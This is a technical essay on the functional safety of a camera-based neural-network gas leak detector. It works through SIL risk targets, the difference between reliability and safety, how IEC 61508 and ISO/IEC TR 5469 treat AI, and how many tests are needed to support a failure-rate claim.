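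The controller waits for three "leak" results in a row to limit false alarms. At one picture a second, the camera takes about 31.5 million pictures a year, almost all of them without a leak. If a single "leak" result closed the valve and the owner would accept one spurious trip a year, the network could give a false alarm on only about 3 in 100 million pictures. If three results in a row were necessary and the errors were independent, it could give a false alarm on about 3 in 1,000. In practice the errors would not be independent, because a cloud of steam mistaken for a leak stays in view for many seconds. The gas also keeps spreading while the controller waits. Raising the threshold for a "leak" result would also reduce false alarms, but the network would miss more leaks.

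Some missed leaks are also more dangerous than others. Suppose 80% of leaks are small and have a 0.4 probability of killing someone, and 20% are large and have a 0.9 probability, so the average is still 0.5, as in the original calculation. If the pathway misses 0.002 of leaks and all of these are large, fatal events happen 1.8 times in 10,000 years, almost double the target. If it misses only small leaks, they happen 0.8 times. Multiplying the PFD by the average probability of death is therefore safe only if the leaks that the pathway misses are no more dangerous than the rest. The pathway might miss large leaks because a cloud that fills the whole picture may have no visible edge and look like fog, although large clouds are perhaps easier to see in general.

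### Why "detect a leak" is not a complete specification

For a conventional gas detector, engineers can write down what counts as detection. Lundteigen reproduces a specification for offshore detectors that measure gas at one point. It sets alarm levels as percentages of the lower explosive limit, the smallest concentration of gas in air that can ignite. In general areas, the lower alarm must sound at no more than 20% of this limit and the higher alarm at no more than 30%. An infrared detector should respond within five seconds. Once the concentration passes the alarm limit, the alarm should reach the operator's screen within two seconds. A technician can check these requirements with test gas and a clock.

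A picture does not measure gas concentration directly. Burton discusses a similar case, the requirement that a vehicle "detect a pedestrian in the road". Before anyone can test this, the developer has to define what counts as a pedestrian, how far away or partly hidden a pedestrian can be before the system is no longer required to detect one, and how many misclassifications in a row the vehicle can tolerate. For the gas plant, the developer has to decide which gases count, how large a release must be, how much of the plume a pipe may hide, and how long the network may take to detect it.

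The developer can answer these questions for the safety function as a whole. For example, the valve might be required to close within 15 seconds of the start of any release above 0.1 kilograms per second from pipework in the camera's view (again illustrative). Engineers could test this with staged releases. But the requirement does not determine the correct result for every picture, because a wisp of steam and a small gas leak may look almost the same. Burton considers it infeasible to specify the correct output for every input in all but the most trivial applications of machine learning.

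Burton's alternative is a kind of contract. The developer lists assumptions A about the environment and the rest of the system, and guarantees G that the output must fulfil whenever the assumptions hold. Since nobody can prove this for every input to a realistic system, the developer aims for a minimum probability:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

where AC is the acceptance criterion. For the gas plant, each input would be the series of pictures from one leak, G would be a timely run of "leak" results, and AC would be 0.999, to match the network's share of 0.001. Other guarantees can limit how the errors are distributed, for example by setting a maximum number of errors in a row or requiring similar error rates for different kinds of input. Such a guarantee could prevent all the misses from falling on large leaks.

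According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a vague specification can undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety, because the safety function depends on the specification. For example, the network's 0.001 has no defined denominator until someone decides whether a pinhole leak counts.

### Describing where the network will work

The contract's assumptions include a description of the operating environment. The Bureau of Indian Standards text advises developers to define the environment's boundaries as precisely as possible, either as a range of input data or as a profile of real-world use. For the gas plant, the limits would cover light levels, rain, fog, the distance to the pipes and the appearance of the gas against its background. To calculate a failure rate, the developer also has to know how often each condition occurs during leaks.

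Suppose the network misses 0.0005 of leaks in clear air and 0.02 in fog, and that 5% of leaks happen in fog. The overall figure is:

0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0015

The network exceeds its share of 0.001, and fog accounts for about two thirds of the misses. Excluding fog from the description would bring the network's figure down to 0.0005 but would not make the plant safer. Leaks would still happen in fog, and if the pathway did not operate then, it would fail on all of them. That is 5% of all leaks, or 25 times the budget for the whole pathway. The exclusion helps only if the owner shuts off the gas in fog or provides other protection for those hours.

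Even an accurate description can go out of date. A contractor may put up scaffolding in front of the pipes, or the owner may install a steam vent after the developer has collected the training pictures. Burton notes that the safety argument needs separate evidence that its assumptions are valid and stay valid during operation. In the gas plant, someone has to check the camera's view before the scaffolding goes up, because the 0.999 applies only while the assumptions hold.

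## Why a reliability argument is not a safety argument

The gas plant's network is allowed to miss at most one leak in 1,000. A supplier might try to show that it meets this limit with evidence that it classifies 99.9% of pictures correctly, or that it runs for a year between errors. Both figures describe reliability, but the plant could still be dangerous if both were true.

Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) defines *reliability* as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is about harm. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, while the IEC's definition allows a tolerable amount of risk.

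Ladkin (2016), in *Does "reliable" mean "safe" and or "secure" or neither?*, compares two imaginary programs. The first does its job 99 times out of 100 but kills 20 people the other time. The second does its job only 80 times out of 100 but never harms anyone. The first program is more reliable, but it kills an average of 0.2 people per run. In another email in the same thread, Ladkin describes a person tied to a chair in front of a marksman who intends to shoot. The person is safe if the rifle is completely unreliable.

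Leveson points out that a chemical plant can make its product reliably while releasing toxic material. She also describes a pressure tank whose strengthened walls make it burst less often but do more damage when it does, because the pressure is higher. *Safety*, a chapter of a machine-learning textbook, adds that a relief valve could make a tank safe even if its walls were thinner and less reliable.

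The gas plant could also be safe but unreliable. Suppose the controller closes the valve whenever the network's computer crashes, and the computer crashes every week. The plant would keep stopping, but each crash would leave it in its safe state.

### What the three options have to do with reliability

In his 2018 email, Ladkin wrote that accepting the risk, removing the network and mitigating the risk are options concerning safety, "but not (or not much) reliability". Taking the network out of the safety pathway or adding a conventional gas detector can reduce the risk, but neither makes the network itself more reliable, and the detector probably makes the plant trip more often. Retraining the network to ignore steam could make it more reliable without preventing any deaths.

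Ladkin had drawn the same distinction when he complained that a summary of "AI safety" research lacked any link to harm. The summary listed data poisoning, poor interpretability, undesirable bias, and training-set inference (recovering information about the data used to train a model). Ladkin thought all of these affected reliability, and wrote that he and his colleagues had been pointing out the confusion between reliability and safety for three decades.

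He was right that the list did not show how its topics could lead to harm, but a developer can sometimes show this, and a topic's relevance to safety depends on it. If an attacker added pictures of leaks labelled "no leak" to the gas plant's training data, the network might miss a real leak and leave the valve open, and someone might die. An attacker who only inferred what was in the training data would not keep the valve open. Poor interpretability would not by itself keep it open either, but it would make it harder to show that the network rarely misses leaks.

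*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) reports no consensus on what makes a research topic part of AI safety. In 2019, Ladkin called the IEC's definition of safety too indirect because it defines a straightforward concept, safety, in terms of a complicated one, risk. He suggested defining safety as the analysis and avoidance of harm.

### Two alarm thresholds

Suppose that at one setting of the controller's alarm threshold, the gas plant's network misses 4% of leaks and causes one spurious trip a year. At a lower threshold it misses 1% of leaks and causes twelve spurious trips a year. These figures are illustrative, like the leak frequency of one in ten years and the 0.5 probability that an unstopped leak kills someone. If the rest of the pathway never fails, the frequencies of fatal events are:

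0.1 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.002 per year

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per year

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks missed | 4% | 1% |
| Spurious trips | 1 a year | 12 a year |
| Average time between errors of either kind | About a year | About a month |
| Average time between fatal events | 500 years | 2,000 years |

Lowering the threshold makes errors twelve times more frequent but fatal leaks only a quarter as frequent, so reliability falls while safety improves. The plant still isn't safe enough, because the whole pathway is allowed to fail on at most 0.2% of demands.

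Leaks are so rare that almost every error is a spurious trip. At the higher threshold, only about one error in 250 is a missed leak, so the time between errors contains almost no information about the dangerous ones. An owner who judged the network by that figure would choose the higher threshold.

This comparison assumes a specification that requires the network to report leaks and raise no alarm otherwise. If the specification covered only the response to leaks, lowering the threshold would improve reliability from 96% to 99%. A developer therefore has to know which errors are counted in a reliability figure before using it in a safety argument.

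### Accuracy and missed leaks

*Accuracy* is the proportion of correct predictions on a fixed data set. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes it from reliability, which depends on the inputs a system receives in use. A data set may not represent those inputs, and even if it does, accuracy is an average and can hide the errors that matter.

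The gas plant's camera takes about 31.5 million pictures a year. If there is one leak in ten years and the network has ten pictures in which to detect it, an average of one picture a year matters for detection. A network that classified every picture as "no leak" would be more than 99.99999% accurate and would never cause a spurious trip, but it would miss every leak.

This useless network would also pass a test of *robustness*, the property that small changes to an input do not change the output. The textbook chapter expresses it as follows, where d measures the distance between two inputs and ε is a small limit:

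if d(x, x′) < ε, then f(x) = f(x′)

A network that always gives the same output satisfies the robustness condition for every image, because the condition doesn't require the output to be correct. Robustness can still help a good network in fog or poor light.

Developers usually include a larger share of leaks in their test data, which removes the most extreme version of the problem. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures, 100 of which show leaks, and two networks each make ten errors, so both are 99% accurate. If one network's errors are all false alarms and the other's are all missed leaks, the first detects every leak and the second misses 10% of them.

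*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar criticism of average metrics in automated driving. Errors about nearby objects are usually more dangerous than errors about distant ones, but a standard average counts them equally. The standard loss functions used in training also don't account for how dangerous an error is, although mistaking a person for road is worse than mistaking a bus for a truck. Developers can give dangerous errors more weight in the loss, or include more examples of dangerous cases in the data.

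Even the miss rate on leak pictures is not the miss rate on leaks. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to get from one to the other for an aircraft braking system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs while they taxi. The safety assessment allows the network and its associated processing to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The network receives twelve pictures in the time available, and the system confirms a sign if at least six of them produce a detection. It therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more pictures. If p is the probability of missing the sign in one picture, and misses are independent, the probability of missing it altogether is:

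P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i pictures out of twelve. With p = 0.1, the result is about 0.00005, a quarter of the limit. A network that misses the sign in one picture out of ten would be good enough.

This result depends mainly on the assumption that misses are independent. If glare instead hid the sign in either all twelve pictures or none, the system would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit, even though the network's miss rate per picture would be the same. Abrecht and colleagues note that networks can also detect an object only sporadically in a short video, even when the pictures hardly change, so it is not safe to assume either that misses are independent or that they always occur together.

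### Where reliability belongs in a safety argument

The distinction between safety and reliability has limits, because a SIL target is a probability that a safety function works. If the gas plant's pathway may fail on at most 0.002 of demands, it must be at least 99.8% reliable at closing the valve during a leak. Pai also notes that the numerical safety objectives for aircraft equipment can serve as reliability targets. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes SILs as one example of how safety-critical fields link reliability to the consequences of failure.

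The developer therefore needs evidence of reliability. The gas plant's 0.002 is relevant to safety because it comes from a hazard analysis, covers only failures to act on a leak, and accounts for how often leaks kill. A figure for the network's accuracy or time between errors is not linked to harm in any of these ways.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not help engineers find the design problems that cause systematic failures. Pai, however, assigns a failure probability to a network, while acknowledging that this departs from conventional practice. He justifies this by arguing that even a fixed network's errors have a long-run frequency.

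Pai's reasoning answers the claim of infeasibility in principle, though it leaves open how well anyone can measure the frequency. The other half of the objection still holds, because the gas plant's developer could not tell from a miss rate of 1% that the network had learned to recognise technicians instead of gas. The developer needs the rate to compare the risk with the target, and other methods to find out why the network misses leaks.

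Safety and reliability are most closely linked when the equipment has no safe state. An aircraft in flight, unlike a gas plant, cannot stop. Ladkin mentions United Airlines Flight 232, which lost the use of all its control surfaces in July 1989. Its crew tried to land at Sioux City using only the difference in thrust between two engines. NASA and Boeing later flew an MD-11 whose control system used a neural network to translate the pilot's ordinary commands into differences in thrust. If such a network stopped working when the pilot had no other means of control, the loss of function would itself be the hazard.

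A network that runs continuously can still be unsafe, because it can command the wrong thrust. Aircraft safety assessments therefore count both loss of function and malfunction as failures. Pai found that an earlier assessment of the braking system had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. He corrected this because an alert can be missing even when all the equipment is available and working.

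### When spurious trips become dangerous

A spurious trip counts against reliability. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, lists false alarms and safe shutdowns among the symptoms of failure. In the gas plant, a trip normally leaves people safe, but it can endanger them if, for example, the gas fuels a generator that powers the fire pumps, or workers have to enter a hazardous area to restart the flow.

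At the lower threshold, the plant has eleven more spurious trips a year and 0.0015 fewer fatal leaks. Lowering the threshold would make the plant more dangerous if each spurious trip had more than about a 1 in 7,300 chance (0.0015 / 11) of killing someone. The developer has to analyse the trips as a hazard before treating a lower threshold as an improvement.

The safe action can also depend on the situation. Leveson gives the example of automatic train doors, which must stay closed unless the train has stopped at a platform, but must open anywhere in an emergency evacuation. A system that always defaulted to closed doors could trap people in an emergency.

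Frequent trips can also lead staff to switch off the protection. Over ten years at the lower threshold, they would see about 120 spurious trips and one real leak. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, report that studies repeatedly find operators modifying their instructions, even in nuclear power plants. Breaking the rules often appears rational given their workload and available time. Someone who has restarted the gas plant after several false alarms might reasonably expect the next alarm to be false too.

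Suppose the staff bypass the network for 3% of the year, or about eleven days, and leaks are equally likely at any time. The pathway then fails on all leaks during the bypass and on 1% of the others:

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01 ≈ 0.04

This is the same failure rate as at the higher threshold. Bypassing the protection for less than one day per spurious trip would cancel the whole benefit of the lower threshold. The safety requirements should therefore cover the number of spurious trips, even if none of them can hurt anyone directly. The owner also needs a way to record bypasses, and needs to use other protection or shut down while they last.

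### Harm without a failure

Critics of IEC 61508 argue that it treats safety as a matter of device failure. The developer has to show that a safety function rarely fails, but people can also be harmed when every device works as specified.

Leveson gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers would expect. The software's designers had been told that such signals meant the spacecraft had landed, so the software shut down the engines and the spacecraft crashed. Both the legs and the software met their requirements. According to Dulac and colleagues, most software-related accidents result from errors in the requirements. Rushby (1994) had already warned in *Critical System Properties* that correct operation can have serious consequences when the requirements are flawed.

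The same thing could happen in the gas plant if the specification required the valve to close only for releases above 0.1 kilograms per second. A release half that size might collect in an enclosed workshop and explode. The camera, network, controller and valve would all have worked as specified, so the accident would not count towards the pathway's PFD.

Part of this dispute is about the word "failure". Avižienis and colleagues also say a system fails when it meets a specification that does not adequately describe its function. IEC 61508 includes specification mistakes among the causes of systematic failures, and its lifecycle requires developers to identify hazards before they specify any safety function. The criticism is therefore too strong if it means the standard ignores bad specifications. It applies better to the numerical targets, because a developer can meet a PFD target for the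 wrong function.

The problem is worse for a neural network because nobody can write down the correct output for every picture. Leveson points out that without stated or assumed requirements there can be no failure, because any behaviour is acceptable. A supplier could then describe a missed leak as outside the network's requirements, which would improve the reliability figure without making the plant safer.

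ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals with this kind of harm under the name *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but its intended function is inadequate for the situation. Abrecht and colleagues describe the standard's model, in which a *triggering condition* activates a *functional insufficiency*, a weakness in part of the system. This produces an *output insufficiency*, which may lead to hazardous behaviour.

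For the gas plant, the triggering condition might be fog. The functional insufficiency would be that the network had never learned to recognise leaks in fog, and the output insufficiency would be a series of "no leak" results. The hazardous behaviour would be leaving the valve open, and a test of the electronics would find no fault.

ISO 21448 also requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to monitor vehicles in use for new risks. The gas plant's owner could do the same, for instance by reviewing the camera's pictures after every leak that another detector or a worker reports. Missing a leak in fog would be a systematic failure under IEC 61508 and the result of a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448. Either way, the plant's risk estimate has to include the missed leak.

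## What the standard says about neural networks

Even if the gas plant's network meets its share of the risk target, the developer still has to show that it complies with IEC 61508, which contains very little about AI. In the 2010 edition, which is still in force, the main reference is a row titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in Table A.2 of Part 3, which lists techniques for designing the architecture of safety software. There is no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1, and it is "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. The plant's target of 0.002 failures per demand is in the SIL 2 band, so the developer has to work out whether the row applies to a network that detects leaks.

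### Two readings of Table A.2

Fault correction means that a running system repairs or works around its own errors. Nearby rows list techniques with a similar purpose, such as fault detection, error-detecting codes and *graceful degradation*, in which a failing system drops its less important functions first. The next row, *dynamic reconfiguration*, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault, has the same grade at SIL 2 to 4.

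Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that the standard addresses AI that reacts to faults in the control system, because such reactions would make the system unpredictable. They argue that AI performing the control function itself is a feature of the system, not a reaction to a fault. Under this narrow reading, the row does not cover the gas plant's network, which looks for leaks in the pipework, not faults in the controller.

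Part 7 describes the technique as AI-based systems that help with forecasting and correcting faults, maintenance and supervision "in a very efficient way". Engineers might derive the rules of such a system directly from the specification and check them against it. This sounds like a rule-based program, since nobody can derive a neural network's weights from a specification.

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) instead treats the row as a general warning against AI at SIL 2 and above. It bases this reading on a companion table, C.2, which lists properties that safety software should have, including correctness with respect to the safety requirements, freedom from design faults, simplicity, predictable behaviour and a design that engineers can verify and test. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, also applies the row to AI in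 general. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) connects the row with dynamic reconfiguration, as the narrow reading does, but still concludes that current standards do not recommend AI. Lundteigen takes the strictest view, writing in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI.

The wording of the row favours the narrow reading, but the group that maintains Part 3 was not sure either. Audrey Canning, who led the group, described its discussions in the IET presentation *Functional Safety and AI* (2020). In July 2019, nine years after the edition appeared, the group agreed that it should at least clarify whether the standard banned AI.

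Even on the narrow reading, the rest of Part 3 applies to the gas plant's network, because it is still software in a safety pathway. Whatever the row means, the properties in Table C.2 are hard to achieve without an explicit specification or reviewable code, as Lundteigen notes. Braband and Schäbe still want an assessor to examine the network's mathematical model. They also want the network's behaviour to be predictable in a statistical sense, with part of the budget for dangerous failures set aside for it.

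According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, the standards derived from IEC 61508 for railways, process plants and machinery are just as strict. The paper names ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, as the only safety standard that allows AI, because ISO 26262 doesn't mention AI. Analog Devices draws the opposite conclusion, that car makers should in theory fall back on the guidance in IEC 61508 because ISO 26262 doesn't cover AI, but the omission is weak evidence for either view.

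### What "not recommended" requires

IEC 61508 grades techniques separately for each SIL. According to Lundteigen, a developer must use a mandatory technique and must explain leaving out a highly recommended one. The developer can replace a recommended technique with another of similar capabilities without justifying the choice. "Not recommended" means that the standard strongly advises against the technique, and a developer who uses it anyway should justify doing so. Because this grade still allows the technique to be used, Lundteigen's explanation is hard to reconcile with her statement that the 2010 edition does not permit AI.

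A cautious developer would prepare the justification even under the narrow reading, because an assessor may prefer the broad one. For the gas plant, the justification might begin with the reason for using a camera. A conventional detector responds only to gas that reaches it, and outdoors the wind may carry the gas away. The developer would then explain what replaces the usual evidence for each property in Table C.2. For instance, tests with staged gas releases might replace a review of the code.

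The grade also depends on how much risk reduction the pathway must provide. Suppose the owner adds the conventional gas detector, which fails on 0.05 of demands, independently of the camera pathway. The camera pathway could then fail on 0.04 of demands, because 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002. A target of 0.04 is in the SIL 1 band, where Table A.2 does not recommend against AI even under the broad reading. The developer would still need evidence that the network meets this easier target.

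### Usage levels and technology classes

The uncertainty about the 2010 edition led to a separate technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. According to Canning's IET presentation, the group approached the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI in September 2019, and the two organisations approved work on the report in May 2020. They published it in January 2024, and this is the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted. The report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions.

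TR 5469 gives an example classification scheme with two scales. The *usage level* describes how directly the AI affects a safety function. The last column of this table adds examples from the gas plant.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make automated decisions about its function | The network closes the valve |
| A2 | Works inside the system but cannot make such decisions | A network warns a technician that the camera lens is dirty |
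| B1 | Helps only with development, but can make automated decisions about the function | A tool sets the controller's alarm threshold |
| B2 | Helps only with development and cannot make such decisions | A tool suggests test pictures and an engineer selects them |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A network regulates gas pressure, which changes how often leaks occur |
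| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two | A network sorts video clips on an isolated computer |

TR 5469 gives diagnostics as an example of level A2, but notes that the evaluation can change if the diagnosis is critical to safety. If the plant relied on the lens warning to keep the camera working, a missed warning could disable the whole pathway. Level C also includes AI that clearly provides extra risk reduction and whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable.

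The *technology class* describes how far engineers can assure the AI:

- **Class I:** they can develop and review it using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** the existing standards are not enough, and engineers cannot find methods that give the technology the properties it needs.

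The scheme combines the two scales as follows:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Apply existing standards | Apply existing risk-reduction concepts and additional requirements suited to the usage level | No sufficient methods known in January 2024 | Offline only |
| D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Online learning possible |

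The restriction to offline learning is less firm than it appears in the table. Elsewhere, TR 5469 advises engineers to consider "very carefully" any system that changes its own behaviour before using it at levels A to C. This advice would be unnecessary if the restriction were absolute.

The combined table has no scale for the SIL, so the same cell can contain a function allowed to fail on one demand in 20 and another allowed to fail on one in 20,000. In 2020 Canning listed the SIL among the things the framework did not yet include. A classification therefore cannot replace the gas plant's numerical target.

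The target affects the classification indirectly, because class II requires methods that achieve the *necessary* risk reduction. Suppose the available methods can show that the gas plant's network misses fewer than one leak in 100, but not fewer than one in 1,000. The network might then be in class II at a plant that needs only the weaker result and in class III at this one, which needs the stronger. Because the class depends partly on whether the safety argument works, the developer cannot look it up from the type of network.

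### Classifying the gas plant's network

The developer first divides the network into its technical elements, because they can belong to different classes. TR 5469 puts the C++ libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic in class I, since engineers can review them systematically under Part 3. The trained model, including its weights, is more likely to be in class II or III.

An annex to TR 5469 shows how this division works in practice by going through the techniques in Part 3 one by one. Engineers can apply coding standards to the libraries, but applying them to the model would be very difficult. Certified tools are available for converting a trained network into running code, but training usually relies on uncertified commercial software. Formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, is possible to some extent but hardly for a whole AI system.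 Black-box and statistical testing also work for AI. The annex does not interpret the row on AI fault correction and notes only that the requirement is under review.

The next step is to determine the usage level, which is A1 because the network's output closes the valve without anyone's approval. A less demanding usage level does not always mean a lower risk. Having an operator confirm each alarm might change the level to A2, but if the network missed a leak, the operator would have no alarm to confirm and the valve would stay open.

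The learning restriction causes no difficulty because the weights are fixed before installation. The developer must then classify the trained model. TR 5469 allows class I if engineers set the parameters by hand or can analyse and verify the parameters that a learning algorithm produced. Canning's IET presentation includes some deep networks in this class if they are simple enough. A network with millions of weights that processes camera images is not simple enough, so it belongs in class II or III.

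To place the model in class II, the developer has to select the properties that matter, find methods for achieving each of them, and set acceptance criteria. TR 5469 arranges this work around three stages: acquiring data, training, and producing outputs. The gas plant's developer has some advantages, because the camera always shows the same pipework and the network has only two possible results. Canning points out that an AI system is easier to validate if its inputs have clear limits, and contrasts a motorway with an unrestricted town. But fog, steam and unusual gas clouds still make the developer's task difficult.

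A reasonable provisional classification is therefore level A1 and class II. It would become class III if the developer could not find methods to show that the network misses at most one leak in 1,000. Canning's 2020 presentation classified deep learning less favorably, placing it in the category without known mitigations, with a pedestrian-detecting brake as the example. It also reported some agreement among safety practitioners that complex AI was not appropriate directly in the safety loop.

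If the network turned out to be in class III, adding conventional protection would not fully solve the classification problem. Suppose new gas detectors met the whole target by themselves and the network remained as an extra way to close the valve. The network would move to level C, where the combined table still lists no methods for class III. It could not move to level D while it could still close the valve. A literal reading would thus discourage the owner from keeping a network that might prevent some deaths. Canning is more flexible and accepts complex AI in some indirect roles if a hazard analysis identifies suitable mitigations. That seems more sensible for the gas plant, where the main danger from the extra network would be an unnecessary shutdown.

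### Ladkin's criticism of TR 5469

In a 2024 paper, Ladkin questions whether TR 5469's description of AI systems fits all safety applications. He quotes a passage that attributes the capability of AI to a *model*, which represents knowledge, and an *algorithm*, which uses the model to produce results such as predictions. He compares the model to an oracle that the algorithm consults. According to the passage, the algorithm, like a software library, contains little knowledge about the system's purpose, so engineers can often assure it with existing methods.

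Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive control, which NASA tested on a modified F-15 fighter. The fighter's control system used a neural network to let the pilot fly normally even when some control surfaces had failed. As he describes such systems, sensor data feed a model of the aircraft and its surroundings. The adaptive controller uses this model to command the actuators, and the aircraft's response changes the next sensor data.

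The adaptive controller would have to serve as the algorithm, but it doesn't fit that role because it contains the neural network, embodies the system's purpose, and can directly cause harm when it makes mistakes. It also produces commands rather than predictions, a difference Ladkin considers irreconcilable. He concludes that TR 5469 will not adequately address the safety of adaptive controllers.

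The text that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted differs from the passage Ladkin quotes. It divides AI into a model and its *parameters*, which hold most of the knowledge. A neural network inside a controller fits this description, with its layers as the model and its weights as the parameters. In both versions, predictions are only an example of an output, as Ladkin acknowledges for the one he quotes. The objection to the division itself is therefore much weaker.

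His point about feedback is stronger. According to a note in TR 5469, its three-stage diagram leaves out the feedback loops of AI systems that change the real-world situation, as a flight controller does continuously. In the example scheme, a controller that keeps learning in flight also cannot be classified as level A1.

The criticism matters less for the gas plant, whose network only has to classify pictures as showing a leak or not. For such systems, Ladkin thinks the developer needs to know which questions the rest of the system will use the model to answer, and whether its answers are accurate. He calls a model *vague* if these questions do not always have a definite real-world answer, as when a faint wisp could be steam or gas. A vague model can still be accurate. It can also be *traceable*, meaning it can provide a chain of reasoning to justify an answer. The gas plant's network might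 be accurate enough, but it is not traceable.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition adopts the technology classes from TR 5469. In the IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1, the scope includes class I software, and includes class II software only in combination with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is still in preparation. Class III software is out of scope. According to a note, developers can apply the idea of a SIL to the hardware that runs software of any class. A SIL certificate for the gas plant's computer would therefore be no evidence that the plant's neural network can detect leaks.

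The IEC's draft of Part 3 has a different scope. It lists class I and then classes II and III together, and mentions TS 22440 only in a note as a source of further details. Taken literally, Part 3 would apply to software that Part 1 leaves out and for which, according to TR 5469, no sufficient methods are known. But Part 3 is meant to be used only with Parts 1 and 2, so a developer could hardly rely on its wider scope alone. According to the foreword to the IEC's committee draft, the only requirements on AI are references, in the scope, to external guidance. The draft contains no new method for assuring a neural network.

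Voting on the final draft closed on 13 November 2026. The IEC's catalogue entry for Part 1 still lists the edition as in development and gives no result. The 61508 Association's estimate of publication in early 2027 is therefore still plausible.

The list of changes in the final draft of Part 1 includes a clarification of AI by "software technology class" but no separate requirements for AI. The lists for Parts 3 and 7 do not mention AI, so it is unclear from them whether Part 3 still covers class III and what has happened to the row on AI fault correction. If the committee kept to the 2025 foreword, it should have removed the row, since a grade of "not recommended" is more than a reference to external guidance.

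Part 3 also gains an annex on "data driven systems". The headings in the 2025 draft suggest that this term means configurable systems rather than machine learning. They distinguish systems with a few configurable parameters from systems that engineers can configure extensively, and do not mention training.

### The status of ISO/IEC TS 22440

For a class II network, the third edition will be of limited use without TS 22440. The three parts of TS 22440 cover requirements, guidance and examples of application. The committee drafts were open for comment until April 2026 (10 April for Part 3, according to the Serbian standards institute). ISO and IEC have not yet published any of the parts.

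Part 1 will be the most important for the gas plant because it turns the subject matter of TR 5469 into requirements. According to the German standards body DIN, these cover processes, methods and architectures for the same three uses of AI. Developers are supposed to apply them together with a functional safety standard, so TS 22440 will not replace IEC 61508. If the third edition appears first, its scope will include class II software, but developers will lack the additional requirements they are supposed to apply.

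### What a developer can claim today

For now, a developer can claim conformity only with the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. In the gas plant, the developer could claim it for the electronics in the camera and the controller, and probably for the code that runs the network. The trained weights are difficult because the methods in Part 3 do not show that they are correct. To claim that the whole safety function conforms at SIL 2, the developer would have to persuade an assessor that other evidence achieves the same aims.

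Nobody can claim conformity with TR 5469, because it contains no requirements. Developers can still describe how the scheme applies to their network and which parts of the guidance they followed. Ladkin notes that courts and other organisations use IEC documents, even informative ones, to judge how the profession views its own practice. After an accident, a company might therefore have to explain why it ignored TR 5469. The drafts have less authority, and the IEC warns against using its 2025 draft of Part 3 for reference purposes.

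The IET's 2024 guide acknowledges this gap between AI and conventional good practice, and says developers should fill it with "alternative safety arguments". Developers still have to justify the system against the principles in the regulations and standards, but can use different techniques. The guide also warns that following its advice may not be enough to comply with the law.

A defensible claim for the gas plant would state that the hardware and supporting software conform to the 2010 edition and that the network is class II at usage level A1 in the example scheme of TR 5469. It would also need a separate argument showing that the network misses no more than one leak in 1,000 under the plant's operating conditions. Without such an argument, none of these documents can support a supplier's claim to offer a "SIL 2 neural network".

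## Estimating how often the network will fail dangerously

To claim that the gas plant's network misses at most one leak in 1,000, the developer needs evidence of its actual miss rate. The most direct way to get this evidence is to expose the network to many leaks and count the misses. A short formula gives the number of leaks required, but it is valid only if the tests closely match real use, and engineers have argued for decades about how often they do.

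### How many failure-free tests are enough

Suppose the pathway from camera to valve fails on a fraction p of demands, and the result of one demand does not affect the next. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer chooses n so that a pathway exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For the plant's illustrative limit of 0.002, n is 1,497. If the pathway passes that many tests without a failure, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that its PFD is below 0.002. When p is small, n is about 3/p for 95% confidence and about 4.6/p for 99%.

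| Claim at 95% confidence | Failure-free tests | Time for that many real leaks, at one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| PFD below 0.01 | 299 | 3,000 years |
| PFD below 0.002 | 1,497 | 15,000 years |
| PFD below 0.001 | 2,995 | 30,000 years |
| PFD below 0.0001 | 29,956 | 300,000 years |

The developer can't wait 15,000 years for real leaks, so it has to stage or simulate them. At ten staged leaks a day, 1,497 tests would take about five months.

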